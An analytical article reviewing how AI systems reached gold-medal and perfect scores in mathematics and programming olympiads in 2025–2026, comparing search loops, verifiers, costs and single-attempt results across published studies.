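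2. It reviews and improves the proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro can think for at most 32,768 tokens per call and almost always used all of them in the first step, so this step provides a second allowance.
3. The same model, now with a verifier's instructions, checks every step. It lists the faults it finds and classes each as a critical error or a gap in the justification.
4. The model can then review the list and delete mistaken complaints. This step is optional.
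5. The model revises the proof, which goes back to step 3.
6. The loop accepts a proof that passes five checks and gives up on one that keeps failing.

Huang and Yang ran the loop repeatedly until they had a proof that passed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5, it solved five of the six problems. They put this at 85.7%, though five out of six is 83.3%. The best-of-32 scores they give for comparison are 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%. (The figure for Grok 4 is higher than the 5 points out of 42, or 11.9%, that Balunovic and colleagues report.)

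In the first version of the experiment, Huang and Yang gave Gemini hints to use induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2. They later removed the hints and still got both proofs, but this took more computing power. They don't say how many runs any of the proofs took, so the comparison with 32 attempts doesn't hold computing power equal. All three models failed on Problem 6.

The best evidence for the loop comes from another contest, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, which took place after the code was published. Balunovic's group ran the code with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it scored 94.5%, which would have ranked third among 434 participants. Gemini without the loop scored 57.7%, which would have ranked 92nd.

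### The same loop on harder problems

The loop did much worse on a harder collection of problems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) describes IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 basic and 30 advanced proof problems that Google DeepMind used while developing its gold-medal model. The advanced half includes 18 new problems written by olympiad medallists, six from the 2025 US olympiad and six altered ones from the 2024 IMO. Human experts graded the proofs.

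| System | Basic set | Advanced set | The 18 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2% | 17.6% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the loop | 69.5% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, public version | 83.8% | 37.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini Deep Think, gold-medal version | 89.0% | 65.7% | 61.1% |

The loop added 14 points on the basic set, 7 on the advanced set and less than 2 on the new problems. Google DeepMind had compared many internal models on this benchmark, which may have inflated its own system's score. Even so, the gold-medal version got only about two-thirds of the points on the advanced set, compared with five-sixths at the olympiad. That supports Epoch AI's view that the 2025 problems were relatively easy.

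The loop scored low despite many attempts. Luong and colleagues allowed up to 30 rounds of checking and revision per run, and up to 100 runs per problem, stopping when a run returned a proof. The verifier accepted proofs for 28 of the 30 advanced problems, passing each proof five times. Together, these proofs earned about as many points as seven or eight perfect ones would have, so most of them were badly wrong.

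Huang and Yang had written that their verifier seldom missed critical errors, and that running it a few more times would very likely catch any it did miss, but they had no measurements of this. Luong and colleagues measured how well models grade proofs, using 1,000 that people had already marked. The models were given only the problem and the proof, and had to sort each proof into one of four categories from correct to incorrect. The most accurate, o3, was right 54% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

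### When solver and grader settle on a wrong proof

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains how a loop can end in this state, which it calls a cognitive well. Revision converges on a wrong proof that both the solver and the grader treat as basically correct.

In each round, the grader lists the faults it finds and the solver tries to remove them. After enough rounds, few of those faults are left, but the ones the grader misses remain, so the loop favours proofs with errors of that kind. Using the same model for both jobs makes this worse, because the grader is likely to miss the same errors as the solver.

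In one rerun of Huang and Yang's loop, the verifier accepted a "proof" that began with an admission that it was incomplete. It contained proofs of two partial results and a statement that the final step was missing. Dang and colleagues ran the verifier on it 20 more times, and it passed six times. When they deleted the admission, it never passed. The solver's instructions call for honest partial results, and the verifier apparently checked whether those results were true but not whether they solved the problem.

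If the checks were independent, a proof with a 30% chance of passing each one would pass five in a row only about once in 400 tries. But with 100 runs, each producing one such proof, the chance that at least one passes all five is about 22%. Repeating the loop until a proof passes therefore also selects for flawed proofs that the verifier accepts. Stroebl and colleagues described the same danger for programs checked by imperfect tests.

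The extra retries probably turned many cases of "no proof found" into wrong proofs. On the 30 advanced problems, the rerun produced 14 correct proofs and one wrong one, according to an automatic grader, and returned nothing for the other 15. When Luong and colleagues let the loop retry up to 100 times, it returned a proof for all but two. Some of the difference between the results comes from the automatic grader, which is more lenient than the experts.

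### Sixty-four checks for every proof

The Chinese company DeepSeek took a more expensive approach, training a better verifier and using it much more often. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began with proofs that mathematicians had scored as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). They trained the verifier to predict these scores and list the faults behind them.

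A verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while reporting faults that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the reported faults were real. With its feedback, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second checker, and the verifier's scores stayed just as accurate.

They then trained the model that writes the proofs. Before this training, it tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The training reward weighted proof quality at 0.76 and honest self-assessment at 0.24, so reporting a flaw received a higher reward than hiding it.

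For the hardest problems, the finished model both wrote and checked proofs in a large search:

1. It wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times.
2. It took the 64 proofs with the best average scores and paired each with eight of its reports, preferring those that had found faults.
3. It wrote a new version of the proof for every pair, which makes 512 new proofs per round.
4. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

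Requiring 64 passes is far stricter than requiring five. A wrong proof that passes 90% of checks has a 59% chance of passing five in a row, but only about a 0.1% chance of passing 64. The stricter rule also rejects more correct proofs. If the checker wrongly objects to a correct proof 1% of the time, the proof passes all five checks 95% of the time, but all 64 only 53% of the time. These figures assume independent errors, which repeated checks by one model may not have, so the model's training matters as well as the number of checks.

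The search solved five of the six IMO problems, and human experts confirmed the proofs. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates where the best human score was 90. On the advanced set of IMO-ProofBench it scored 61.9%, close to the score of the gold-medal version of Deep Think.

Single attempts were much weaker. The model could write at most 128,000 tokens per attempt, and on hard problems it often identified flaws in its proof but reached the limit before fixing them. In a smaller test on 31 candidate problems for the 2024 IMO, Shao and colleagues started 32 separate proofs per problem and had the model write up to eight versions of each. More revision raised the average quality, and the proofs the model scored highest were clearly better than average. However, DeepSeek's own verifier graded this test, so it could miss the same errors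 as the model.

DeepSeek didn't publish a cost. Dang and colleagues estimate that the procedure allows at least 16 × 64 × 64, or about 65,000, calls to the model per problem. At 128,000 tokens per call, that is 8 billion tokens, which would cost over $3,000 at the prices of a similar DeepSeek model. This is an estimated maximum, since most checks would need far fewer tokens and an easy problem would end the search early. But it may undercount the calls, because a single round would take about 33,000 if all 512 new proofs got 64 checks each.

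*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applies the same procedure to a model with 30 billion parameters. The first round generates 128 proofs and checks each one 64 times, which takes over 8,000 calls to the model. For the easier benchmark problems, the developers used only 32 proofs with 16 checks each to save computing power.

### Proving the doubtful steps separately

Dang and colleagues aimed to improve the check without making it so large. Their method works on only about four proofs at a time, using ordinary commercial models:

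1. The model writes four proofs. A grader with strict instructions lists the faults in each, and the method accepts a proof only if it gets full marks three times.
2. If none does, the model picks out up to three statements on which the best proofs depend. It writes each one as a separate problem, together with its negation.
3. New copies of the model, which don't see the original proof, try to prove each statement, while others try to prove its negation. If exactly one side succeeds, the result goes into a shared list of lemmas, or proven intermediate steps.
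4. The model writes new proofs with the list in hand. One of the four copies starts from nothing, in case the others are all on the wrong track.

Steps 2 to 4 can repeat up to three times. For difficult problems, Dang and colleagues run the whole procedure twice and have the model choose between the two results.

A long proof may depend on an unproven claim, for example that a certain sequence never repeats. A grader reading the whole proof may treat the missing justification as a small gap. When the claim is posed as a separate problem, a copy of the model trying to disprove it may find a repetition, which rules out the approach. Proving a lemma can also simplify the task. In one geometry problem, the method guessed and proved that three points lay on one line. Several lines in the problem were therefore the same line, which made the rest of the proof much shorter.

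With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method scored 87.6% on the advanced set at an average of about $9 per problem. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 23.8% with a single call to 85.7%, and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2's from 15.2% to 66.7%.

| Method | Model | Cost per problem | Advanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang's loop | Gemini 2.5 Pro | about $372 | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek's search | DeepSeekMath-V2 | limit of over $3,000 | 61.9% |
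| Dang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $41 | 55% |
| Dang and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $9 | 87.6% |

The drop from $3,000 to $9 overstates what the method achieved, because $3,000 is a spending limit, $9 is the average amount spent, and the $9 result also used a newer and better model. The two rows with Gemini 2.5 Pro make a fairer comparison. There, the method got about twice the score of Huang and Yang's loop at roughly a ninth of the estimated cost. Dang and colleagues concede that their method takes longer to run than a massively parallel one, because some steps can't start until others finish.

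The 87.6% comes from an automatic grader, which compares each proof with a reference solution. In a test on proofs that people had already marked, this grader gave at least 6 out of 7 to 32% of those that people had given 5 or less. Human experts graded one run with each of two earlier Gemini models, and their scores agreed closely with the automatic ones. The result is probably about right, but 30 problems are too few to give a precise percentage.

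### Which part of the remedy worked

To test whether the separate lemmas mattered, Dang and colleagues removed them and had Gemini 2.5 Pro use the tokens for more rounds of ordinary solving and grading. Each problem could use up to 2.1 million tokens, as many as the full method had needed on its hardest problem. This version scored 34.3%, compared with 55% for the full method. Ten repeated runs with another model imply a typical run-to-run variation of about 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap.

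Dang and colleagues argue that the lemmas help because a flawed proof makes the model worse at judging the claims inside it. The direct evidence for this is weaker. They had the model try to prove or refute each of 73 extracted statements twice, once in isolation and once with the original problem and two earlier attempts at it. It settled 30 in isolation and 25 with the extra material. They emphasise that 20 of the 30 successes disappeared when the material was added, but 15 other statements were settled only with it, and a split of 20 to 15 could easily be chance. The lemmas clearly help, but that could be because they divide the problem into parts that fit into one call, and not because they keep the model away from a bad proof.

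The method's grader is also deliberately harsh. On the 1,000 human-marked proofs, it passed 17% of the bad ones and rejected 26% of the good ones. A version that could also read several earlier attempts at the problem agreed with the human marks much more often and rejected only 9% of the good proofs, but it passed 27% of the bad ones. The method seemed to work less well with this more accurate grader. When the grader wrongly rejects a proof, the method revises it again, which may even improve it.

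### What the public models could already do

The same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about a third of the points on the six problems in the best-of-32 test and produced complete proofs for five of them in Huang and Yang's loop. So a publicly available model could reach a gold-medal score in July 2025, even though its typical single attempt was poor.

However, those attempts may not have included the finished proofs. On Problem 2, all four of Gemini's tournament winners got zero points, although each was chosen from 32 proofs. Either the model rejected a correct proof every time, or there was none and the loop had to build one by revision. The second seems more likely because the model ran out of thinking tokens on nearly every first draft. Part of the apparent gain from search here comes from a longer attempt spread over many calls.

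How much of this ability the model showed depended on how its proofs were checked. On relatively easy olympiad problems, Gemini's own checks were accurate enough to guide the loop to correct proofs. They weren't accurate enough on the 18 new problems, where up to 100 runs per problem raised the score by less than 2 points. With a different checking method, the same model then scored 55% on the advanced set for much less money.

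None of this shows how OpenAI and Google DeepMind got their results. Google's gold-medal system scored 65.7% on the advanced set, far above the 24.8% of Huang and Yang's loop, so it had some advantage over a public model that checks its own work. Google had given it extra training in proving theorems, and it may also have had a better checker or a much larger search. To separate the effect of training from the effects of checking and search, Google would have to publish the same model's score on a single attempt.

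## 2025 to 2026: the programming world finals and informatics olympiads

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed their mathematics results with similar ones in programming, and again they didn't publish how many attempts their systems made or what they cost. But programming contests record every submission, so outsiders can see how often each system submitted a wrong answer. A team at the chip company NVIDIA also reached gold-medal scores and published a detailed description of its search.

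### How the rules limit guessing

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams. At the 2025 World Finals, each team of three had five hours to work on 12 problems with one shared computer. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. A program has to pass every hidden test to count, teams rank by problems solved, and penalty time breaks ties. For each solved problem, the penalty is the number of minutes until the judge accepted a program, plus 20 minutes for every earlier wrong submission. For example, the team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) solved one problem after 204 minutes with its sixth submission, for a penalty of 304 minutes (ICPC, 2025). Wrong submissions to a problem that a team never solves carry no penalty.

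The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) limits guessing by capping submissions at 50 per problem. Entrants lose no points for wrong submissions, and the judge returns their score on each subtask, which helps them decide what to fix. The ICPC judge returns only a verdict such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded", without identifying the test that failed, according to competitors who discussed the 2025 finals under a post by jonathanirvings.

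Neither contest limits how many programs an entrant can write and discard. The lack of a limit makes little difference to three students sharing one keyboard, but an AI system can write thousands of programs in parallel before it submits anything.

### Twelve out of twelve

At the finals on 4 September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and Google DeepMind's solved 10. The results archive CPHOF (2025) lists St. Petersburg State University as the best human team, with 11.

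In an account reprinted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad says that GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5's solutions to 11 of the 12 problems were correct on the first submission. The experimental model solved the hardest problem on the ninth submission. The models could compile and test code but had no internet access.

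The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system received the same problem document as the students, had the same five hours and submitted to an official ICPC judge. But a competitor in the online discussion quoted an official statement that OpenAI's team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment".

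OpenAI's eight wrong submissions would have added 160 minutes of penalty time but couldn't have changed its position, because penalties only break ties and no human team solved 12 problems. Penalties matter more for Google DeepMind, since two human teams also solved ten. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, give the system a combined time of 677 minutes and say that it would have placed second among the university teams. They don't say whether that time includes penalties. The system made 17 submissions for its ten solutions, according to the competitors' discussion, so penalties could add at most 140 minutes. It also started ten minutes after the students, which could add another 100 minutes over ten problems. With both additions, the total would be 917 minutes, less than the 1,116 minutes of the University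 of Tokyo, the faster of the two human teams.

### What a correct first submission shows

OpenAI got 11 of the 12 problems right on the first submission, a better record than that of many strong human teams. The six teams in seventh to twelfth place each solved nine problems, using 11 to 20 submissions. They each got four to seven of those nine right the first time.

The record shows that the system was good at choosing which program to submit, which is useful because someone who needs a working program usually wants only one. But the record doesn't show how often a typical attempt succeeds. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 50 and writes 500 programs. About ten will be right, and if its own tests rule out all the wrong ones, its first submission will be right, just as it would be for a model that solves the problem every time. On the hardest problem, the system selected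 and submitted eight wrong programs, which the official judge rejected.

Other tests give a rough idea of how well models do in a single attempt. Ficek and colleagues ran several open models on the 2025 ICPC problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model, solved 69.6% of the problems per attempt, or just over eight of the 12. *LiveOIBench*, a test of 34 models on recent informatics olympiads, found that GPT-5 beat most contestants on average but fell short of the top medallists. Neither result shows how GPT-5 would have done in one attempt at the 2025 finals, but both make it plausible that repeated attempts contributed a good deal to its 11 solutions.

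Google DeepMind says that several Gemini agents each propose a solution, run code and tests in a terminal, and then revise their solutions based on all the attempts. This combines parallel sampling with a refinement loop. Lin and Cheng don't give the number of agents or rounds. The system solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours.

One of the ten was Problem C, which no university team solved. The task was to set a network of ducts so that liquid fills every reservoir as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many possible settings. Gemini gave every reservoir a priority value. For any fixed set of priorities, a standard technique called dynamic programming finds the best setting of the ducts. By the minimax theorem, the problem then becomes a search for the priorities that constrain the flow most. That search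 is easy because the function being minimized is bowl-shaped, with a single minimum.

Trying duct settings alone would not have produced this solution, so at least one attempt contained a real mathematical idea. The number of attempts that lacked it is unknown. ICPC confirmed that the submitted solutions were complete and accepted but did not validate the system that produced them.

### OpenAI at the 2025 informatics olympiad

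A few weeks before the ICPC finals, OpenAI entered the 2025 IOI and scored 533.29 points out of 600. The best human score was 591.23, and the gold medal cutoff was 438.3. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) reports that only five of the 330 human contestants did better. OpenAI used an ensemble of general models, none of them trained specially for the contest, and kept to the students' limits on time and submissions. A year earlier, its specially trained o1-ioi had scored 213 under the same limits.

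OpenAI has not said how many programs the ensemble wrote or how it ranked them. It also competed online, with limited supervision. According to committee minutes from the IOI (2025), online companies competed on the honour system, while staff could check companies on site for internet access and human help.

### GenCluster: 5,000 programs per subtask

The clearest account of how search can produce a gold-medal score at the same olympiad comes from NVIDIA. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Their method, GenCluster, treats each of the olympiad's 39 subtasks as a separate problem:

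1. The model writes 5,000 programs for the subtask. The system discards any that don't compile.
2. The system clusters the programs by their outputs on 100 generated test inputs, using the same kind of generators and validators as o1-ioi.
3. The clusters play a tournament. The program with the longest reasoning represents each cluster in ten matches against randomly chosen opponents. In each match, the model reads both programs and picks the better one. Clusters rank by their number of wins.
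4. Starting with the last subtask, usually the hardest, the system submits one program from each cluster in ranked order and then goes round again. When a subtask has full marks, it moves to the next. It stops at 50 submissions per problem.

GenCluster scored 332.27 points with 50 programs per subtask and 446.75 with 5,000. The higher score was about eight points above the gold threshold, but it came from a single run, so a repeat could have missed gold.

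Samadi and colleagues also tried other selection rules on the same 5,000 programs per subtask, with the same limit of 50 submissions:

| Selection rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning first | 277 |
| Largest cluster first | 300 |
| Random choice | 300 |
| Majority vote on outputs | 314 |
| Tournament, with a random program representing each cluster | 406 |
| Tournament, with the longest reasoning representing each cluster | 447 |

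AlphaCode's rule of submitting from the largest cluster first did no better here than choosing at random. The rule works when correct programs are common enough to form large clusters, but they are rare on problems this hard. The tournament scored 147 points more than random selection from the same programs.

Ficek and colleagues later found that the same model scored 40.7%, or about 244 points, with one attempt per problem. They posed each problem whole instead of splitting it into subtasks, so the comparison with GenCluster's 447 points is approximate, but it suggests that repeated attempts and selection added about 200 points. Choosing the 50 submissions at random would have added only about a quarter of that.

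Writing the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens, or roughly 37,000 per program, and the selection tournament took another 7.3 billion. A perfect selector would have scored higher than GenCluster, and the gap in points between GenCluster's score and its coverage grew with the number of programs. More test inputs separated right programs from wrong ones more cleanly, but they also split the programs into more clusters, which made it harder to choose among them.

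### Learning from the judge

NVIDIA's next method, GenCorrect, used far fewer programs and made more use of the judge's replies. Ficek and colleagues describe five rounds, in each of which the model writes up to 200 programs for the whole problem and the system submits ten that differ from each other as much as possible. The next round's prompt includes the best score so far on each subtask and three of the earlier programs. The five rounds use all 50 submissions and up to 1,000 programs per problem, compared with an average of 32,500 programs for GenCluster.

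The team trained two models, the small Nano-CC and the large Ultra-CC, on worked solutions from a stronger model, then tested both on the 2025 IOI.

| | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per problem | 291 | 304 |
| One round: 200 programs, 10 submissions | 361 | 344 |
| Five rounds: 1,000 programs, 50 submissions | 468 | 502 |
| 200 programs, no submission limit | 461 | 505 |

After one round, Ultra-CC had gained 40 points over a single attempt, about a fifth of what perfect selection from 200 programs would have added. By the fifth round, its gain had nearly matched that of perfect selection. Ultra-CC also wrote 800 more programs in the later rounds, so the judge's feedback doesn't account for all of the improvement. On the ICPC problems, where the judge gives no partial scores, Ultra-CC improved only from 9.0 problems to 9.6 and stopped improving after two rounds. Ficek and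 colleagues attribute this to the less informative feedback.

### Beating the top score at the 2026 olympiad

NVIDIA ran an adapted version of Ultra-CC during the 2026 IOI, before the organisers published the problems. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The top human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). NVIDIA followed the limits on time, internet access and submissions, but its entry was unofficial and nobody from the olympiad supervised it.

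The system wrote 200 programs per problem in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the last, or 1,800 per problem in total. In the final round, it ran the programs on generated inputs and ranked them with a scoring script that the model had written. It used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips over two five-hour sessions, which is at most 7,600 chip-hours, compared with ten hours of work by one student. Ficek and colleagues state that the comparison did not use equal resources, and they don't give a cost.

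The developers also accepted worse individual attempts so that they could make more of them. They stored the model's numbers at lower precision and changed other settings, which together made it 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. This trade makes sense for a system with 50 submissions and a good way of choosing them, but not for a user who wants a single answer.

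The larger final round may not have affected the score much. In five runs after the contest, the standard method with 1,000 programs per problem averaged 521.7 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, a range that includes the live score. The lowest run scored just below Xu, so beating the top human was likely but not guaranteed.

### Why programs are cheaper to check than proofs

Ultra-CC began as Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general model that NVIDIA also tested on mathematical proofs. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a search for olympiad proofs much like the one Nemotron-Cascade 2 used, with 64 model calls to check each proof. Comparing this search with Ultra-CC's shows how much the computation needed for checking differs between proofs and programs.

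In the final round of the IOI run, the model wrote 50 generators and validators and a scoring script for each problem. Even if that means 50 of each, it is only about 100 model calls for 1,000 programs, or one call for every ten programs. The system could then run all the programs on 100 inputs without using the model. Running a program is also a more independent check than asking the model that wrote it for an opinion, because the output doesn't depend on how convincing the model's reasoning was.

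Still, generated tests can show only that two programs disagree, not which one is correct, so GenCluster used as many tokens on its tournament as on writing programs. For some problems, a slow but simple program can supply the right outputs for small inputs, a method o3 had arrived at when solving the 2024 olympiad problems. A written proof has no comparable check unless someone translates it into the language of a proof checker.

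### Optimisation contests and a $1,300 win

Checking is easiest in optimisation contests, where no answer is simply right or wrong. The Japanese website AtCoder calls these contests "heuristic". Each has one problem, such as planning a factory's production, and a program's score depends on how good its plans are. An entrant can run two programs on many inputs and keep the one that scores higher, so selection needs little judgement. The main danger is choosing a program that happens to suit those inputs. To guard against this, AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) bases the final ranking on inputs that the provisional ranking didn't use. Its rules let entrants resubmit without penalty after a five-minute wait.

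GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won the 2025 final, beating an OpenAI model by about 9.5% after ten hours.

In December 2025, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a regular four-hour AtCoder contest against about 800 people. The company published what the win took:

- 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both at high reasoning effort
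- about $1,300 in total, of which about $1,000 went on model fees

That is roughly 21 cents per call. ALE-Agent wrote several programs in parallel, summarised what it had learned from their results, and used the summary to write the next ones. The problem involved machines that make apples and machines that make other machines. ALE-Agent's winning program gave value to machines that weren't running yet, and it escaped poor plans by rebuilding large parts of them at once.

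Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models. The agent's method impressed him, and he had not anticipated it, but after reading the logs he still thought people were more accurate thinkers. He attributed the agent's advantage to an overwhelming amount of trial and error combined with reasoning. That view fits ALE-Agent's wider record. It had often ranked highly in earlier contests without winning any, and its overall rating was equivalent to 66th place among active users. The $1,300 is therefore the cost of its best result, and spending the same amount again would not reliably win first place.

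### The 2026 AtCoder finals

By the 2026 World Tour Finals, OpenAI's system was well ahead of the best people. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the system won the two-day heuristic final even though the organisers picked a problem meant to favour humans. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

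OpenAI also won the algorithm final, in which programs must give exact answers. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300. Two of the problems went unsolved by any human. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the system solved three problems quickly, but two hours in, it had made several failed attempts at the other two, D and E. It solved D after about three hours and E later.

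OpenAI's Borys Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness to scale up computing during the contest. OpenAI didn't publish the number of attempts or the cost. Minaiev said that OpenAI's systems couldn't have solved most of these problems six months earlier, which suggests that the model had improved. The system also needed persistence, since it spent hours on D and E, but those hours could reflect either longer attempts or more of them.

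### Full marks for about $5 a problem

Released models can now handle an informatics olympiad without a large search. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a public leaderboard, gives a model one run on each of 18 problems from three olympiads, including the 2026 one. The model can write and test code as an agent, but it gets no scores from the judge and must submit a single program at the end.

In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100%. Vals AI lists average costs of $5.31 and $6.50 per test, which appears to mean per problem, and average times of 24 and 32 minutes. At those prices, a whole olympiad would cost less than $40. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91% at $7.98 per test. Some of the models may have seen the older problems in training, but Vals AI says the 2026 problems came out after the models were trained.

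These runs still involve trial and error, since the agent can test and rewrite a program many times before it finishes, but the total amount of work is far smaller. Astra used just under a million tokens per problem. NVIDIA's live run wrote 1,800 programs per problem. If these were as long as the same model's programs on the 2025 problems, about 84,000 tokens each, the run used about 150 million tokens per problem. It scored 535 points instead of 600.

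## 2026: perfect olympiad scores from single attempts

Large searches also became less necessary in mathematics. In 2025, gold-medal scores came either from unreleased models that made an undisclosed number of attempts or from loops that reran a public model until a proof passed its own checks. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in single attempts. NVIDIA's search system scored 30 of the 42 points in the same olympiad and used about 1,500 times as many tokens as Claude Opus 5.

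### Four solutions to every problem

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the model received each problem with an instruction to write a rigorous, self-contained proof. It had no tools or surrounding software, so it couldn't run code, look anything up or hand a draft to another copy for checking. It worked at maximum reasoning effort and could use up to 256,000 tokens per attempt. The model's knowledge ends in May, before the students sat the olympiad on 15 and 16 July 2026.

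Opus 5 wrote four independent solutions to each problem, and Anthropic counted all 24 instead of picking the best. Anthropic had a model write a marking scheme for each problem and checked it against published solutions. Three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview) then judged every solution separately. A solution counted as correct only if all three marked it correct, and all 24 passed.

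Human experts also graded the first solution in each problem's packet. Anthropic had specified this choice in advance, so nobody could pick out a good solution. The experts gave all six solutions full marks, for a total of 42 out of 42.

One of the 24 solutions needed a second try because the model reached the token limit before finishing. Anthropic had it start again at a lower effort setting. Anyone can see that a proof is unfinished without knowing whether it would have been right, so this isn't selection in the usual sense. But a user who ran the model only once would have got no finished proof, so a strict count should treat the first attempt as a failure.

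### How good the judges were

The human grades matter because two of the three judging models had recently done much worse than Opus 5 on a similar contest. In March 2026, MathArena, an evaluation platform run by ETH Zurich, tested models on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks for six proofs over nine hours. Enterprise DNA reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4%, while GPT-5.4, at very high effort, scored 95.24%.

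Grading a proof against a marking scheme is easier than writing the proof, so a model that solves half the problems may still grade proofs reasonably well. But the six human grades are the strongest part of Anthropic's evidence.

The USAMO scores also show that the improvement wasn't limited to one company. The top models scored close to zero on the 2025 USAMO. A year later, GPT-5.4 scored the equivalent of 40 points out of 42, four months before Opus 5's perfect score at the IMO.

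### What 24 out of 24 can prove

If Opus 5's average success rate on these six problems is p, the chance that all 24 attempts succeed is at most p²⁴, even if some problems are harder for it than others. At p = 0.88, that chance is about 5%, so with 95% confidence, the average success rate is above about 88%. Counting the unfinished attempt as a failure reduces this lower limit to about 82%.

The result is weaker evidence about other olympiad problems, because the 24 attempts cover only six problems. Four attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would be only six independent observations, and the lower limit on the success rate would fall to about 61%. Relying only on the human grades also leaves six observations and gives the same limit. For any single problem, four successes in four attempts rule out only success rates below about 47%.

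The six problems were at least a better test than the 2025 set, which had five fairly easy problems and one that no AI system came close to solving. The gold medal threshold fell from 35 points to 29, which suggests students found the 2026 problems harder. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's results, all six members of the second-placed US team got full marks on Problems 1 and 4, but the team earned only 27 of the 42 available points on Problem 3. GMA Network reports that seven of the 666 contestants got a perfect score.

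Opus 5 could use up to 256,000 tokens in each single attempt, about eight times the limit per call for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Huang and Yang's 2025 loop. This gave it room to draft, check and rewrite a proof within one attempt. None of its score came from search amplification, because there was no selection among finished attempts.

### How Nemotron got 30 points

NVIDIA's system also worked without tools, a proof checker or internet access, but it needed a large search. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe how it used three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, the general model behind NVIDIA's informatics entry:

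- the original model, as released
- an SFT version (for supervised fine-tuning), which learned from 414,890 examples of writing, correcting and judging proofs, generated with DeepSeek V4 Pro
- an RL version, which learned by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that the original solved in one to three out of four attempts

For each olympiad problem, the system followed these steps:

1. Each version wrote 128 proofs, 16 from each of eight prompts. The prompts suggested different strategies, such as proving small lemmas first, comparing several routes or looking for counterexamples. This gave 384 first attempts.
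2. The SFT and RL versions judged every proof eight times each. They listed its faults and scored it on the scale that DeepSeek had used in 2025, where 1 means a complete proof. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments were 1.
3. If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the best so far and attached up to eight critiques to each. Every version then wrote four revisions of each proof, or 192 in all, which went through the same judging. The search could run for eight rounds.
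4. Once a version had an accepted proof, it stopped writing, while the others finished the round. A problem could therefore end with up to three finalists. If the judges had accepted nothing, the highest-ranked proof was the only finalist.
5. All three versions graded each finalist 16 times on the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7. The system submitted the proof with the highest average over these 48 grades.

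Official IMO graders marked the six submitted proofs. The system got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, which put it one point above the gold threshold.

| Problem | Points | Round that produced the proof | Tokens until the proof was ready | Total tokens | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5.57 million | 218 million | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 227 million | 318 million | 670 |
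| 3 | 1 | 1 | 106 million | 641 million | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 20.4 million | 231 million | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 36.4 million | 253 million | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 312 million | 650 million | 1,246 |
| All | 30 | | 707 million | 2.31 billion | 4,785 |

A GPU-hour here is one hour on one of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. The total equals about 530 chips running throughout both four-and-a-half-hour sessions.

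### An early plateau

The system finished the four correct proofs within 76 minutes of the start of their sessions, and the other two within 100 minutes. It found nothing in the remaining time that improved its score.

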